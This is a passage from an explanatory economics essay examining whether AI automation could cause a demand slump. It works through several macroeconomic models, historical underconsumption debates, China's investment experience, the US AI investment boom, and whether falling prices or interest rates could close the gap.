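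The example economy used earlier, whose owners also begin with 40% of income, gives the same result. If their share rises to 43% while they still spend half of it and firms still invest 20, output settles at 20 ÷ (0.43 × 0.5), or 93.

Owners in Fornaro and Wolf's model want to save more, but firms don't want to invest more, so output falls until the income that owners would have saved disappears.

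Allowing investment to change doesn't prevent the slump. Better automation encourages firms to buy machines, but weak sales discourage them, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Firms therefore don't buy the machines they would need for the full 10% gain. Even a firm that automates can sell less than before if its lower costs attract less business than it loses to the general fall in spending.

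The exact cancellation comes from the particular equations Fornaro and Wolf chose. The most important assumption is the fixed real interest rate, because a central bank would normally cut it if unemployment rose. They fix the rate to show what automation does without a policy response, and they do not predict a slump. They also point out that if AI sped up long-term growth, investment and owners' consumption might rise enough to increase demand.

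### Full employment, inflation and the liquidity trap

If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same AI produces a boom. Firms invest heavily in new machines at first. Workers consume less for a while, because their share of income falls before output has grown much. As the machines accumulate, output grows enough for workers to consume more than they did before AI, even though their share is smaller.

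The early danger in this boom is inflation, not unsold goods. Machines have taken over some tasks, so firms will employ everyone only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through higher prices. Inflation later dips slightly below its target as the new machines make workers more productive. A central bank that insisted on stable prices from the start would have to keep interest rates higher, and some people would lose their jobs.

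Weak demand can return later. The natural interest rate, at which total spending equals potential output, rises while firms are building machines. Once they finish, it falls below its starting level because workers' smaller share of income holds back consumption. If it falls below the lowest rate the central bank can set, the economy enters a liquidity trap. The central bank can't cut rates further to restore full employment, and weak sales then discourage investment too.

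Whether the trap appears depends heavily on the starting interest rate. In Fornaro and Wolf's main example, the real rate starts at 5.5%, and AI never brings it close to zero. They get a trap by adding a version in which safe bonds start with a real return of about 0.5% and the central bank cannot push that return below zero.

They recommend subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labour. Either policy restrains inflation by lowering employers' costs. It also supports the income of people who spend most of what they earn. In the model, a tax on owners pays for the subsidy.

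### An economy with almost no wages

Imas considers a far larger change, in which AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. People also do some baseline spending that doesn't depend on their income. With no investment, output equals consumption:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average propensity to consume from extra income)

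The average propensity to consume is the mean of workers' and owners' propensities, weighted by their shares of income. Before AI it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Afterwards it is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Baseline spending | 38 | 40 |
| Average propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Output | 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100 | 40 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 52 |

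Prices fall by 30%, but baseline spending rises only from 38 to 40, because Imas assumes that people already have nearly everything they want. If firms still produced 100, people would spend 63.5 and save 36.5. Imas sets investment at zero, so nobody borrows the savings, and output falls until saving reaches zero.

Imas then adds investment, which makes up 15% of output before AI. To keep output at 100 after AI, investment would have to rise to more than 50% of output. He doubts that firms could find that many profitable projects, even if interest rates fell as far as they could. Instead, output drops to about 37. Investment makes the slump worse in this version because firms with fewer customers also buy fewer machines.

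Imas gives several reasons for thinking the economy won't shrink like this. Even people who expect very fast progress in AI usually assume a gradual transition. Humans may keep an advantage in work that requires physical presence, personal trust or a legally responsible person. Rich people have always found new things to buy, and businesses would look for ways to sell to them. He also expects governments to respond before GDP starts falling, for example with more social insurance or shorter working weeks.

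He concludes that the labour share would have to fall a long way before output shrank, but with his numbers this is true only if cheaper goods increase baseline spending substantially. If baseline spending rises only to 40, as in his example, output drops below 100 as soon as the labour share falls below about 57%. To keep output at 100 with a labour share of 5%, baseline spending would have to double. The case against a collapse therefore depends mainly on new wants and new investment, and less on workers keeping most of their present share.

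Imas contrasts this with *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, where the problem is too little saving. In that model, wages fall because long-lasting software gradually replaces the programmers who wrote it. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while the stock of physical capital shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off, whereas a higher saving rate would deepen the slump in Imas's own model.

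### A stress test of the layoff loop

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a loop much like Citrini's. AI lowers the labour share by replacing workers, while new tasks for people raise it. When sales fall short of what firms expected, their margins shrink and they automate faster. If new tasks appear quickly enough, the labour share holds up. If AI advances somewhat faster, the share declines and then stabilizes. Beyond a certain speed, weak sales and automation reinforce each other, and the share falls towards zero unless the government intervenes.

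Chen also defines Ghost GDP precisely, as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total wages. If output grows by 6% and total wages by 4%, Ghost GDP is two percentage points. It would still be two points if owners bought everything that workers couldn't, so it measures a widening gap between output and wages, not a shortfall in demand.

In the simulations, if AI capability grows by 20% a year and the government does nothing, consumption falls by 5 to 12% over ten years. With growth of 40% a year, consumption falls by 15 to 30%. For comparison, US consumption fell by 5% in the recession of 2007–09. In the 20% scenario, a transfer programme worth 10% of output that starts within six months keeps the labour share above 40%.

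Chen then ran 2,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. In the median simulation, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers and no crisis followed. About 14% of the simulations produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. A crisis occurred only when adoption was rapid, weak sales strongly encouraged further automation, and many of the high earners who do much of the spending lost their jobs. The 14% depends on the parameter ranges Chen chose, so it isn't an estimate of how likely a crisis is.

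Chen's equations force workers' and owners' propensities to consume to add up to 1, which makes crises more common in the model. Workers spend 85 cents of each dollar, so owners can spend only 15, although Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents for capital income. With Chen's figures, shifting $100 from wages to profits reduces consumption by $70. If owners spent 35 cents of each dollar, consumption would fall by $50. Chen acknowledges that the restriction strengthens the feedback and justifies it as a cautious choice for a stress test.

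The model is weakest in how it treats owners' savings. Investment is part of total demand, but in the main equations it does not respond to extra saving. The short proof of the runaway case also has a problem. In its stability equation, faster displacement and stronger feedback bring the labour share back to its steady level, but the argument works only if they drive it away. The speed at which the loop runs out of control is therefore better treated as an assumption than a proven result.

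The evidence that the loop has begun is also weak. Chen compared 22 broad groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But much of the difference was already there between 2015 and 2019, and the additional slowdown could be due to chance.

### How the models differ from the old theory

The models disagree most about what happens to the income that workers lose.

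| Model | What happens to the lost wages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Owners and AI suppliers receive them and buy nothing from the industry | The industry's revenue falls, but it still sells all its output |
| Fornaro and Wolf | Owners try to save part of them, and the interest rate stays fixed | Output falls by 7% |
| Imas | Owners save most of them, and there is no investment | Output falls by 48% |
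| Chen | Owners save most of them, and weak sales speed up automation | No crisis in the median simulation, but a severe one in 14% |

All four models are closer to the over-saving theories of Malthus and Hobson than to the claim that workers cannot buy back what they produce. Fornaro and Wolf's model also includes Keynes's correction to Hobson, because its firms foresee the weak sales and don't order the extra machines.

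The wage-output gap alone does not cause a slump in any of these models. Fornaro and Wolf's economy and Imas's both start with owners receiving 40% of income, and both initially sell everything they produce. The trouble begins when the workers' share falls, as in Rodbertus's theory, but a falling share isn't enough to cause a slump either. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, workers end up with 57% of output in both the slump and the boom. Output starts at 100, then falls to 93 if the real interest rate stays fixed or rises to 110 if the central bank maintains full employment. The wage-output gap is 40 in the slump and 47 in the boom, so the economy with the larger gap sells more.

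## Whether investment can replace household buying

In the AI version of the example economy, firms could produce 130, but workers and owners would buy only 84.5 of it. Everything would still sell if firms bought the remaining 45.5 as investment, which would raise investment from 20% of output before AI to 35%. A building boom could push investment that high for a few years. Keeping investment there is harder, because firms buy machines to sell what the machines make, and consumers would be buying a smaller share of output than before.

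### Tugan-Baranovsky's machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist who briefly served as Ukraine's finance minister after the Russian Revolution, thought that investment could replace consumption indefinitely. According to *Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism* (Burlamaqui, 2025), Keynes and Joseph Schumpeter later praised him as a pioneer of business-cycle theory.

In a 1901 book on commercial crises in England, Tugan-Baranovsky argued that machines create demand just as workers do. When a machine replaces a worker, shops sell less food and clothing, but other firms sell the machine, its fuel and its oil. Total sales can therefore grow while people consume less. Luxemburg reports in *The Accumulation of Capital* that he supported this with numerical tables, including one in which total wages fell by a quarter every year.

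Suppose that in the example economy total wages fall by 25% a year, owners keep consuming 20, output grows by 5% a year, and firms invest whatever is left.

| Year | Output | Workers' consumption | Owners' consumption | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 105 | 45 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 110.3 | 33.8 | 20 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 115.8 | 25.3 | 20 | 70.5 |

Consumption falls from 80 to about 45, yet firms sell everything they make.

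Tugan-Baranovsky took this argument to its limit in a passage that Bukharin quotes in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925). He imagined machines replacing every worker but one, so that "one single worker would keep the entire colossus of machines in motion". He admitted that his conclusion might sound like nonsense, but he argued that the owners would still have no trouble selling their output after the working class disappeared. If they chose to consume less themselves, industry could mine coal and iron to expand the mining of coal and iron, until the minerals ran out.

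He accepted that crises happen but blamed them on industries growing out of proportion to one another, for example when new steelworks produce more steel than the makers of machines and railways can use.

### Production for nobody

Luxemburg thought Tugan-Baranovsky's theory described "production for production's sake". In her summary, the coal industry expands so that the iron industry can expand, which lets the machine industry expand, and so on in a circle. She called this an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air". She complained that he treated sums that worked on paper as proof of how real economies behave. She also pointed out that total wages were rising in every capitalist country, as he had to admit.

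Rosa Luxemburg argued that capitalist firms need customers outside the capitalist economy, such as peasants and colonies. A world economy run by AI would have no such customers, just as Ford's version of the cotton South has no outside buyers.

Luxemburg asked who benefits from all this production, which is a different question from whether it would sell. A mining company will buy a drill if it expects to make money from it, even if its only customer is a steelworks that makes drills. The Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin had a more practical objection. He argued that coal and iron either serve only to produce more coal and iron, or also supply textile mills, breweries and railways. He thought the first case was pointless. In the second, better machines turn out far more cloth and beer, and somebody has to buy them.

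The German Marxist Karl Kautsky, whom Luxemburg quotes, explained why the link between production and consumers is easy to miss. A peasant household once grew flax and made its own linen. By 1900, hundreds of firms might contribute to a single shirt, including the makers of the rails and steam engines that carried the cotton. A country that specialized in rails and engines could seem to produce without regard to consumers, even though its products were ultimately used to supply them with goods such as shirts.

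### Why more investment requires faster growth

Two economists expressed this objection mathematically. One of them, Evsey Domar, wrote in 1947, in a passage quoted by the economist Bill Mitchell, that building a factory "increases productive capacity and it generates incomes". The income lasts only while the builders are at work, but the capacity remains. If investment stays at the same level, it adds to capacity every year without raising demand further. The HET Website, an online history of economic thought, describes this as a race between capacity and demand.

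Harrod (1939), in *An Essay in Dynamic Theory*, had already worked out how fast output must grow for firms to be satisfied with what they have built:

required growth rate = share of income saved ÷ capital needed for one more unit of yearly output

Harrod called this the warranted rate of growth. If people save 10% of income, and it takes $4 of capital to produce another $1 of output a year, the economy has to grow by 2.5% a year.

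With the same figure of 4, the economy in the table gets into trouble quickly. The investment of 40 in year 2 adds 10 to capacity, and the 56.5 in year 3 adds another 14. By year 4 firms could produce about 129, but they sell only 116. Tugan-Baranovsky could reply that they should use the idle machines to build still more machines. That would work on paper, but growth would then have to speed up as consumption shrank:

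| Share of output invested | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 35% | 8.75% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 100% | 25% |

His economy is therefore possible in principle, as long as machines can multiply that fast and their owners never stop reinvesting.

The example economy with AI invests 35% of output, so it would have to grow by 8.75% a year. After ten years, output would be about 301. Firms would invest 105 of it, and workers and owners would consume 196, more than twice as much as at the start. Investment can stay at 35% because consumption is growing just as fast. Investment makes up for households' smaller share of output, but households still have to buy more each year.

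An ordinary economy could not grow by 8.75% a year for long because it would run out of workers. Harrod used the term "natural rate" for the fastest growth that population and technology allow. If AI can do most kinds of work, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, and this is the best reason to think investment could stay high.

Firms also have to expect this growth. If they expect output to rise by 5% instead of 8.75%, they need new machines worth only 26 (5% of 130, times 4), which is 19.5 less than people want to save at full output. By the formula in the earlier discussion of wages, output would settle at 26 ÷ 0.35, or about 74. Firms that had expected output to grow by 5% would instead see it collapse, and would probably order even fewer machines the following year. Harrod thought this kind of growth was highly unstable because small disappointments lead firms to cut orders,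 which causes larger disappointments.

Harrod accepted that some investment doesn't depend on next year's sales, such as spending on long-range projects and on new ways of making what firms already sell. Much AI investment is of this sort. For example, an insurer might buy computers to replace clerks without expecting to sell more policies, though it can automate each job only once.

### China

China shows that a large economy can invest more than 35% of its output for decades. According to the World Bank, household consumption was about 40% of China's GDP in 2024, compared with 68% in the United States. Investment was also about 40% of China's GDP, roughly twice the American share, and down from above 45% in 2011. Chinese households receive a fairly small share of national income and save around a third of their disposable income, so their position somewhat resembles that of households in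 the AI example.

China could sustain heavy investment for a long time because its economy grew so quickly. In 2007 it grew by 14% and invested about 40% of GDP, or roughly 3 yuan for each extra yuan of yearly output. In 2024 it invested about the same share but grew by only 5%, or about 8 yuan for each extra yuan of output. Part of the increase reflects the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and machines, which rises as a country accumulates more of them. But China had also built flats that nobody lived in and factories with too few customers.

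The strains were plain by 2025. China's National Bureau of Statistics reported that property investment fell by 17% that year and total fixed-asset investment fell by 3.8%, the first annual drop in decades. Factory-gate prices had fallen year on year in every month since October 2022. The government campaigned against what it called "involution", meaning price wars between firms with too much capacity. GDP still grew by 5%, but rising net exports accounted for about a third of that growth, and China's goods trade surplus reached about $1.2 trillion.

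China's experience therefore gives more reason to think that investment can reach high levels than that it will remain useful for long. State banks and local governments there kept up lending and building that private firms seeking a profit might have abandoned. China could also sell its surplus goods abroad. One country with high AI profits and low wages could do the same, but all countries could not do so at once.

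### AI-run firms as customers

Machines might also become customers. In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff writes that AI billionaires expect to sell to AI systems when people no longer have jobs.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* describes an economy of this kind. It starts with a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots. A venture capital fund run by an algorithm then buys the company, which switches from batteries for family cars to batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the result would be an economy that Alexander calls "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". It could build mines, roads and robots for ever and show all the usual signs of growth.

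In his simplest case, one company buys steel and makes mining robots, and a second buys the robots and makes steel. This is Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron example without its one remaining worker.

Such a loop would have final demand as national accountants define it. Suppose the steel company makes steel worth 100, and the robot company turns it into robots worth 150. The steel is an intermediate good because it ends up inside the robots. The robots are investment because they will work for years, so GDP is 150 even though nobody consumes anything. The steel company earns 100 but needs 150 to buy all the robots. The robot company has 50 left after paying for its steel, which it can lend to the steel company. If it keeps the 50 in the bank instead, robots worth 50 go unsold, so a demand gap can arise even in an economy without people.

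The same rules apply to selling things to AI systems today. When a company buys electricity and chips for its AI, accountants treat the electricity as an input to whatever the company sells and count the chips as investment. In both cases the customer is the company, which has to expect a profit from the purchase.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that economists exaggerate the difference between human and AI buyers. When a population grows, the additional people supply more work but also buy more goods, so they don't cause a glut. Byrnes thinks the same would be true of a growing population of AI systems. They wouldn't need to want films or fast cars, because wanting to carry out large projects would also lead them to buy goods. Jeff Bezos, for example, spends part of his Amazon fortune on rockets, and the economy would not collapse if everyone had similar tastes.

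He also regards the line between inputs and final goods as partly a legal convention. Food that a slave owner gave to slaves counted as a cost of growing wheat, like fuel for a tractor. If the same people became free and bought the same food, it would count as consumption and GDP would rise, even though the farm produced the same output.

Byrnes's comparison works if AI systems control money and spend it on their own aims, but less well if people own the systems. A company's AI may order rockets, but if the rockets lose money, its shareholders can stop the orders. The company's spending then depends on expected profit, and the Harrod–Domar problem returns.

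Alexander himself doubted that the loop would arise in an economy with human owners. The first companies have to sell to people, later companies sell to those companies, and each chain ends with human shareholders. A rich person could pay for a pointless loop, but has little reason to. He thought loops might still form by accident, or that a philanthropist might set up an automated charity to fund mathematics forever. He joked that an economy that outgrew its few billion human customers might end up fetching them glacier water from Pluto, and thought this would be a good outcome for a while if every citizen owned shares. He worried more that automated companies would be nearly impossible to regulate.

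### How much AI investment supports US demand

So far, AI investment is much smaller than the example requires. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* adds up the kinds of investment that AI is most likely to affect: data centres and power, computing equipment, software, and research. Together they make up about 7.7% of US GDP, and only some of that is related to AI. Data centre construction grew by about 40% in a year but was only 0.1% of GDP.

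These categories contributed 0.76 percentage points to GDP growth in the first half of 2025, nearly half of the total annual rate of about 1.6%. They contributed 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to 2019, so only the extra 0.35 points or so can plausibly be due to the AI boom. The Economic Policy Institute adds that a third or more of the equipment may be imported, which creates demand in other countries. If a third of the extra spending went to imports, the boom added about 0.23 points, or one-seventh of growth.

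Business investment outside these categories was shrinking, so AI spending was supporting total investment even though its contribution was modest. The institute concluded that AI spending had not by itself kept the United States out of recession.

Spending has grown since then. In February 2026, Bloomberg put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for the year at about $650 billion, or around 2% of US GDP, though some of it goes abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending and private investment together grew faster than GDP. When that happens, imports or falling inventories usually make up part of the difference, so the headline investment figures probably still overstate the support for American production.

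In the example economy, investment must rise by 15% of output to offset a halving of the wage share. The US wage share has fallen by much less than that, so the present investment boom is large enough to offset the extra saving. The boom would have to be several times larger to offset mass displacement of workers.

### If the boom ends

The Economic Policy Institute thinks the boom could end quickly. It found that US shares were more expensive relative to company profits than at almost any time except around 2000. Many of the firms competing to lead in AI will fall behind, and investors will then sell their shares. Doubts about whether AI can make large profits at all would also bring down the other AI firms' shares.

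Lower share prices reduce consumption somewhat, and they can also reduce investment by making it harder for AI companies to raise money. How much this matters depends on how much outside money those companies need. Using data through the end of 2025, the Economic Policy Institute found that US firms as a whole could pay for nearly all their investment out of current profits. By October 2026, though, AI companies were borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres and energy, according to NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026). NPR also cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the S&P 500's gains since early 2024.

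AI can be useful to its customers without being profitable for its investors. If several companies offer similar models, competition may push prices so low that none of them earns back what it spent. Data centre construction would then fall just as cheap AI gave other firms more reason to replace workers. In the saving–investment condition, planned saving would rise and planned investment would fall.

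There is some evidence that firms automate more during recessions. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied jobs that earlier machines and software could take over, such as clerical and factory work. NPR reports that 88% of the fall in these jobs' share of employment between 1990 and 2017 happened during recessions or within a few months of them. In a 2018 paper, Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared American cities after the 2007–09 recession. In the cities hit hardest, employers raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere did, and kept them high for years. Firms in those cities also invested more in computers.

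Job losses during recessions don't prove that recessions cause automation, since weak sales also make firms dismiss workers they had no plan to replace with machines. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries and found in 2017 that industries with many routine jobs did not have slower employment recoveries in recent decades. The pattern may therefore be limited to the United States. A recession would also leave firms with less money to spend on AI, although renting AI takes less cash up front than buying a robot.

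### Too little saving

The danger discussed so far is that owners save more than firms want to invest. *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes the opposite problem, in which people save too little to maintain the stock of machines.

People in the model live for two periods. They work and save when young and spend everything they have when old, so each new generation has to pay for the economy's capital out of its own wages. Some of the young write code, and the rest provide services that machines cannot. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff calls the second group priests.

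When code begins to last longer, programmers at first earn more, because what they write is worth more. Some priests leave to become programmers, and those who remain can charge more too. The young save part of their higher wages, capital grows, and the economy booms. But as old code accumulates, firms need less new code, and programmers have to compete with what their predecessors wrote. Kotlikoff's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody has needed to hire a programmer to beat people at chess since then. Wages then fall, the next generation saves less, and the capital stock shrinks.

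The young also buy old code from the old, which leaves less of their remaining savings for machines. A hypothetical example shows why the rate of saving matters so much. Suppose the wages of the young fall from 60 to 50, and they now have to spend 15 of their savings on old code.

| | Young save 50% | Young save 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Savings before, all spent on machines | 30 | 54 |
| Savings after wages fall | 25 | 45 |
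| Spent on old code | 15 | 15 |
| Left for machines | 10 | 30 |
| Fall in the stock of machines | 67% | 44% |

Better code raises output, but the loss of machines reduces it. An economy that saves more loses a smaller share of its machines, so its output is more likely to rise overall.

The outcomes of the paper's two simulations, described earlier, also depend on saving. When saving is low, the boom gives way to a lasting loss of income as capital shrinks. With much higher saving, the same improvement in code leaves people permanently better off.

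In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots make people worse off in the long run, while large ones make them better off.

The young in the model cannot afford enough capital to carry into old age, so firms have fewer machines and produce less. Kotlikoff describes this as demand limiting supply, which sounds like underconsumption, but the firms sell everything they produce. The economy would be richer if the old consumed less and left some wealth to their children, whereas in an economy with a demand gap the same thrift would make the slump worse.

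Whether AI leads to too little saving or too much depends largely on what its owners do with their money. Kotlikoff assumes that only young wage earners save. He thinks there is hardly any evidence that people in rich countries care much about the next generation, and prefers his assumption to models in which families behave as if they lived for ever. But older owners can save without caring about the next generation. Many rich people die with large fortunes, and companies retain profits on their shareholders' behalf. The rise in saving by the richest Americans since the 1980s, which Mian, Straub and Sufi documented, also fits poorly with Kotlikoff's assumption.

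Interest rates would help show whether an economy had too little saving or too much, since too little makes capital scarce and raises returns, while too much lowers them. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026), a paper on Kotlikoff's website, projects that ageing will produce a worldwide glut of capital and therefore very low long-run returns.

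## Whether lower prices and interest rates restore demand

If firms don't want to invest everything that owners save, lower prices might still allow firms to sell their goods. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities relied partly on this argument in his reply to Citrini. A stronger version is that AI will make goods so cheap that displaced workers can live well on very small incomes. How far this is true depends on whether a few prices fall or nearly all of them do.

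### When one thing becomes cheap

Suppose the people of a country spend 100 a year, including 5 on legal services, and AI cuts the price of legal work by 80%. Clients can buy the same legal work for 1 and have 4 left for restaurant meals and holidays. Lawyers lose 4 in income, and other businesses gain 4 in sales. If lawyers and clients have the same propensity to consume, total demand doesn't change. People who earn their income outside legal work are better off.

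Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, told the research group Epoch AI that the short run is the difficult part. A neurosurgeon cannot quickly become a plumber, so other industries gain customers before they gain workers. Their prices rise, displaced specialists sit idle, and GDP may fall for a while even though consumers are better off. In Mounk's interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes fixing a dishwasher with ChatGPT's advice. The household got a working dishwasher, but GDP was lower than if they had paid a repairman.

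A fall in price can also make an industry bigger, which economists call the Jevons effect. If AI cut the price of medical scans by 80% and people bought ten times as many, they would spend twice as much on scans as before. Garicano expects something like this in health care and energy.

### When everything becomes cheap

A fall in all prices works differently, because every price is also somebody's income. If firms charge half as much for the same goods, they take in half as much money and have half as much to pay out as wages, rent and profit.

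In the AI version of the example economy, firms could produce 130 but would sell only 104.5. The table shows what happens at that level of production if all prices halve. Firms still buy the same machines, which now cost 10 instead of 20.

| | Original prices | Prices and pay halve | Prices halve, pay does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 130 | 65 | 65 |
| Wages, all spent | 39 | 19.5 | 39 |
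| Owners' income | 91 | 45.5 | 26 |
| Owners' purchases | 45.5 | 22.75 | 13 |
| Investment | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Demand gap | 25.5 | 12.75 | 3 |
| Demand gap at original prices | 25.5 | 25.5 | 6 |

In the middle column, workers and owners have the same shares of income as before, and a fifth of the output still has no buyer. In the last column, most of the gap closes because workers again receive 60% of the value of output. Lower prices help here by moving income from owners to workers.

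Competition can produce this result if it forces firms to cut prices faster than they cut pay. Garicano expects this to happen eventually, because investors can keep building robots until they earn only an ordinary return on them. It had not happened in the United States by the third quarter of 2026, when corporate earnings were growing almost four times as fast as GDP.

None of these price cuts helps the 35 workers who have no income, because someone with no money can't buy a loaf of bread at $4 or at 4 cents. A person with $1,000 a month could buy ten times as much if prices fell by 90%, but the claim that small incomes will be enough holds only if everybody has an income.

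Some things may become free. Garicano gives the example of a villager in Ghana who gets medical advice from an AI doctor. The advice could greatly improve the villager's life without adding to anyone's sales. Imas points out that physical goods will still have a price because firms need energy, land and raw materials to make them.

### People whose money keeps its value

A general fall in prices raises spending by people who hold cash or government bonds. If prices halve, $10,000 in either buys twice as much. The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou argued in 1943 that prices could therefore, in principle, fall far enough to restore full employment. Private loans don't have this effect on the economy as a whole, because borrowers lose what lenders gain. Government bonds are the main exception to this offset, although taxpayers may eventually have to pay more in real terms to service them.

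Lower prices make holders of government debt richer, but the effect on spending is fairly small. Investors hold US government debt worth roughly a year's GDP, so a 10% fall in all prices would raise its real value by about 11% of GDP. If they spent 3.2 cents a year of each extra dollar, as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated for stock wealth, consumption would rise by about 0.35% of GDP, compared with a demand gap of about 20% in the example. Kalecki replied to Pigou in 1944 that a price fall large enough to restore demand would bankrupt many debtors first.

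People with fixed money incomes gain too. A retiree with a private pension of $2,000 a month can buy more when prices fall. US Social Security benefits rise with consumer prices but don't fall with them. These incomes support spending in a slump, but whoever pays them must pay the same number of dollars out of less revenue.

Lower prices can also bring down interest rates, because people need less money for everyday purchases and so have more to lend. Keynes thought this was the main way lower wages and prices might raise employment, but that a central bank could get the same result more safely by creating money.

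### Falling prices and a mortgage

The American economist Irving Fisher explained in 1933 why falling prices can make a slump worse. Debts are fixed in dollars, so they become harder to repay when prices and incomes fall.

The insurance clerk lost a $60,000 job and found another at $40,000. Suppose she pays $18,000 a year on her mortgage, and all prices and wages then halve.

| | Old job | New job | New job, after prices and pay halve |
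|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Mortgage payments | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Left for everything else | $42,000 | $22,000 | $2,000 |
| What that buys, at original prices | $42,000 | $22,000 | $4,000 |

Without a mortgage, she could buy as much after prices fell as before, but with one she has to cut her other purchases by more than four-fifths. Even if prices and pay fell by only 10%, she would have to cut them by 9%. Her lender gains what she loses but probably spends less of it than she would have, and if she defaults, the lender loses as well.

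Fisher described how debtors sell houses and shares to raise money, which lowers the prices of both. When they repay their bank loans, the amount of money in circulation shrinks, and prices fall further. He estimated that Americans had reduced their debts by about 20% by March 1933, but that each dollar bought 75% more than before. By these figures, the remaining debt was worth 40% more goods than the original debt.

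Falling prices don't harm debtors whose pay stays the same. If prices fell by 10% and the clerk still earned $40,000, the money left after her mortgage payments would buy about 11% more. Prices in the United States fell for much of the late nineteenth century while output grew strongly, though farmers with large debts complained. The danger is greatest for people whose incomes fall along with prices, as displaced workers' incomes do.

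### What stays expensive

AI won't lower all prices equally. Garicano expects that land, energy and the human labour firms still need will remain scarce. He points out that planning rules and objections from neighbours stop housebuilding in London, and that better technology won't remove them.

Suppose a household spends $16,000 a year on housing and energy and $24,000 on everything else. If AI makes everything else 90% cheaper, the same standard of living costs $18,400 instead of $40,000. A household with an income of $10,000 a year still can't afford that. If data centres and richer buyers then push up housing and energy costs by half, the total rises to $26,400.

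Services that depend on people can also become more expensive. Garicano explains why in *Can AI solve Europe's problems?*, on the blog Silicon Continent, using an idea from the economist William Baumol. A hairdresser works about as fast as in 1950 but earns far more, because salons compete for staff with industries that have become more productive. Garicano expects the cost of nursing and elder care to rise for the same reason. But that depends on other employers wanting the workers. If AI displaces large numbers of people, many will look for jobs in care, and wages and prices there could fall.

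### Artificial light and the limits of demand

Lower prices sell more goods only if people want more of them. Imas's model of a shrinking economy assumes they mostly don't, an idea he takes from Garicano's example of artificial light. In 1800, lighting a home cost a day's wages. By the 1990s, the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000. In a post that New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025) reproduces, Garicano guessed that people use "maybe 100x" as much light as in 1800 and concluded that "human demand has limits."

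Other estimates of the growth in light use are much higher. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a history of lighting in the United Kingdom, found that the average person used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, while the price fell to less than a three-thousandth of its earlier level. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom* puts the increase at nearly 2,000 times by 2010. Econlife reports a Yale scholar's estimate that is close to Garicano's.

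Lighting can shrink as a share of the economy even when light use rises 6,500-fold. By those figures, spending on light per person roughly doubled at most, while income per person rose 15-fold, so light's share of income fell by more than 80%. Tsao, Waide and Saunders instead found, using data from six continents and three centuries, that light use rises in proportion to GDP divided by the price of light. If income doubles and the price halves, people use four times as much light. Their formula implies that people always spend the same share of income on light, with no sign of satiation.

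This disagreement matters less for total demand, because even if people spent a smaller share of their income on light, they spent the difference on something else. In reply to Garicano, the economist Arnold Kling similarly argued that productivity has grown faster than demand in food and manufactured goods, but more slowly than demand in health care and education. People also start to want things that didn't exist before. Imas mentions air conditioning, international travel and video games, and suggests that AI might add life extension to the list.

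Demand can fall short even if the owners who receive the income never run out of things to buy, as long as their spending grows more slowly than their income and nobody borrows and spends what they save. Straub estimates that American households with 10% more long-run income consume about 7% more, which suggests that households keep finding things to buy as their income grows but save a larger share of it. At that rate, a household whose income doubles raises its consumption by about 60%.

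### How lower interest rates close the gap

A lower interest rate can, in principle, turn excess saving into spending, which is why Keynes criticized Hobson for having no theory of interest. Firms invest more when borrowing costs less, and households borrow more for cars and homes. Shares and houses also become more valuable, and some owners spend more as a result. The effect on saving is less certain, because a person who wants a fixed sum at retirement has to save more when rates are low.

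In the AI version of the example economy, suppose the interest rate is 4% and inflation is 2%, so the real rate is 2%. Suppose also that each one-point cut in the interest rate adds 3 to investment and 1 to owners' consumption. A cut to zero then adds 16 to planned spending, which reduces the demand gap from 25.5 to 9.5. Output settles at about 103 instead of 57. The central bank would have to lower the interest rate to about −2.4% for firms to sell the full 130.

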